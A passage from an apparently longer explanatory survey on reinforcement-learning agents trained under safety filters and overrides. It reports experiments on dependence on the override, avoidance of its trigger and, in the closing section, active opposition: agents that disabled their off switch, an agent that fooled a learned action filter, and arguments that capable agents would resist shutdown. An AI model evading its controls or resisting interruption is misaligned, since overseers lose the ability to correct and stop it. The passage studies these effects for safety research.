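With w = 1, proposals of 3, 2 and 1.2 metres per second receive penalties of 4, 1 and 0.04, so each reduction in speed lowers the penalty. Once the proposal is below 1, the penalty disappears and the ordinary reward can guide the policy to 0.8.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the four ways of recording an override on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Crediting the safe action helped when the filter made the smallest possible correction, but did harm when it substituted a random safe action. According to the researchers, this is because a substitute can be very different from anything the policy would have chosen, and some algorithms learn properly only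 from their own choices. Crediting "slow" is therefore less reliable in practice than it appears in the small example.

### Agents that fail without the override

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022) trained 880 agents and tested each with and without its override to find out whether agents become dependent on an override. In the main task, a simulated spacecraft had to approach another and arrive at less than 0.2 metres per second. The override enforced a speed limit that fell as the two came closer. The results below are for agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, and with a backup controller that took over when a simulated recovery would otherwise fail.

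| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Success with the override | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The fall from 92% to 34% is clear evidence of dependence on the override. A penalty of 0.001 per overridden step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, reduced this dependence in two dimensions but did not eliminate it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did equally well with or without the override. Those trained without the penalty docked only about half the time in either case, so they had little skill to lose when the override was removed.

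Dependence also varied between agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training, so a designer who found one agent independent would have learned little about the next. Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO, which learns from its current policy's actions, than with an algorithm that reuses older experience.

Agents that trained without an override, but lost reward for breaking the safety limits, were consistently among the best. This requires a simulator in which violations do no harm. When training itself has to be safe, the researchers recommend an override with a penalty.

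In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a filter and an additional reward for proposing safe actions, then removed the filter. In a simulated navigation task, policies trained with the filter alone did much worse without it, while those also trained with the safety reward could still reach the goal. The combined method also let a real humanoid robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs with no filter running. These trials suggest that the policies learned to act safely, but they don't guarantee it, because a filter's proof of safety applies only while the filter runs.

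### Training for a filter that stays on

Dependence on the override matters less if the override will always be there. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports training with the override in place by proving that a policy trained with no information about its filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The result concerns the policy and filter together after unlimited training, so it doesn't show that the policy would be safe alone or learn quickly.

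Two newer systems use this approach. In *FAITH* (2026), the task reward contains no safety term, but the policy trains through the filter, so its experience includes the effects of the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter both in training and in competitive robot games, so that policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. Even without an explicit penalty, a policy can learn to avoid what triggers an override if the correction lowers its reward, for example by slowing it down. In the go, slow and detour example, the correction does not lower the reward, because "go" and "slow" both earn 8.

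In some systems, the corrections become smaller during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a simulated drifting car whose safety filter changed the steering plan heavily early in training and much less later.

A policy can also be more efficient when it relies on a permanent shield. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy chose both a command and how long to hold it. The shield made longer holds possible, and policies trained without it needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps, even though their reward encouraged stability.

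In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (November 2026) trained drone policies to fly through simulated mazes by imitating an expert controller that had a map, rather than by maximizing reward. A safety layer replaced any acceleration outside an allowed region with one inside it. One group of policies trained with this layer and the other without it. The table gives the number of flights, out of 108, that reached the goal.

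| Training examples | Trained with the layer, layer on | Trained with the layer, layer off | Trained without the layer, layer on | Trained without the layer, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

With the smallest training set and the layer on, policies trained with the layer reached the goal 102 times, compared with 60 times for policies trained without it. The layer had stopped some of the drones in the second group. Because a stopped drone's sensor readings stayed the same, its policy kept proposing the same command and the layer kept reducing it to zero. Policies trained with the layer could avoid this because their corrected commands kept enough forward acceleration.

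With more examples, the order reversed, but the evidence for this is weaker. Each policy flew from six starting points in every maze, and all the counts in the table are multiples of six. This suggests that flights in the same maze usually succeeded or failed together. If so, the first comparison is more like 17 mazes to 10, out of 18, and the later ones are more like 15 to 17 and 16 to 17. The first gap is still large, but the others could easily be due to chance.

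At every training size, policies that had trained with the layer made 24 to 36 fewer arrivals when it was turned off. Most of the additional failures were timeouts. Only six flights hit a wall, all at the same bend and with policies from one training run. The policies therefore depended on the layer more for making progress than for avoiding walls.

Even with the full training set, the layer corrected about two fifths of the proposals. Some of these might not have led to a collision, because the allowed region is smaller than the truly safe one. In a separate check, the typical rejected proposal was only about 2% outside the allowed region.

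### Telling the four responses apart

As with the mice that stopped fleeing, counting overrides isn't enough to show how an agent has responded. Agents that depend on the override and agents that are indifferent to it may both keep triggering it, while the override acts less often both for agents that avoid its trigger and for agents that defeat it. Switching the override off in a simulator and checking whether the danger is gone can help tell the four apart.

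| Response | How often the override acts | What happens when it is off | Evidence from trained systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Often | Performance or safety falls | Docking agents and maze drones |
| Indifference | As often as the task calls for it | The agent follows the policy that is best without an override | Small grid worlds |
| Avoidance of the trigger | Less and less | Behaviour changes little | Simulated quadrotors and a drifting car |
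| Active opposition | Less, although the danger remains | The danger is still there | Small grid worlds and one learned filter |

These categories can overlap. The drones trained with the safety layer depended on it for progress, but most of them also kept clear of walls without it. Avoidance can be useful, as when a robot proposes "slow", or wasteful, as when it takes the detour. The warehouse robot that stays indoors to avoid interruptions is a hypothetical example, but empirical Sarsa did something similar in the grid world with the simulating supervisor, where it chose a less rewarding task that nobody supervised.

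There is less evidence that learning algorithms actively oppose being overridden. Besides the agents that disabled their off switch, Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter. Opposition can also be purely mechanical and require no reward for escaping control, as when ReflexArc's tracking policy cancelled part of its reflex.

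The prediction that highly capable agents would resist being shut down still rests on argument, not on results from these experiments. Orseau and Armstrong respond with a proof that designers could make an idealised agent safely interruptible even if it can learn any deterministic, computable environment. The proof shows that intelligence and indifference to interruption are compatible, but it does not show that ordinary training will produce both, because no computer could run this agent.
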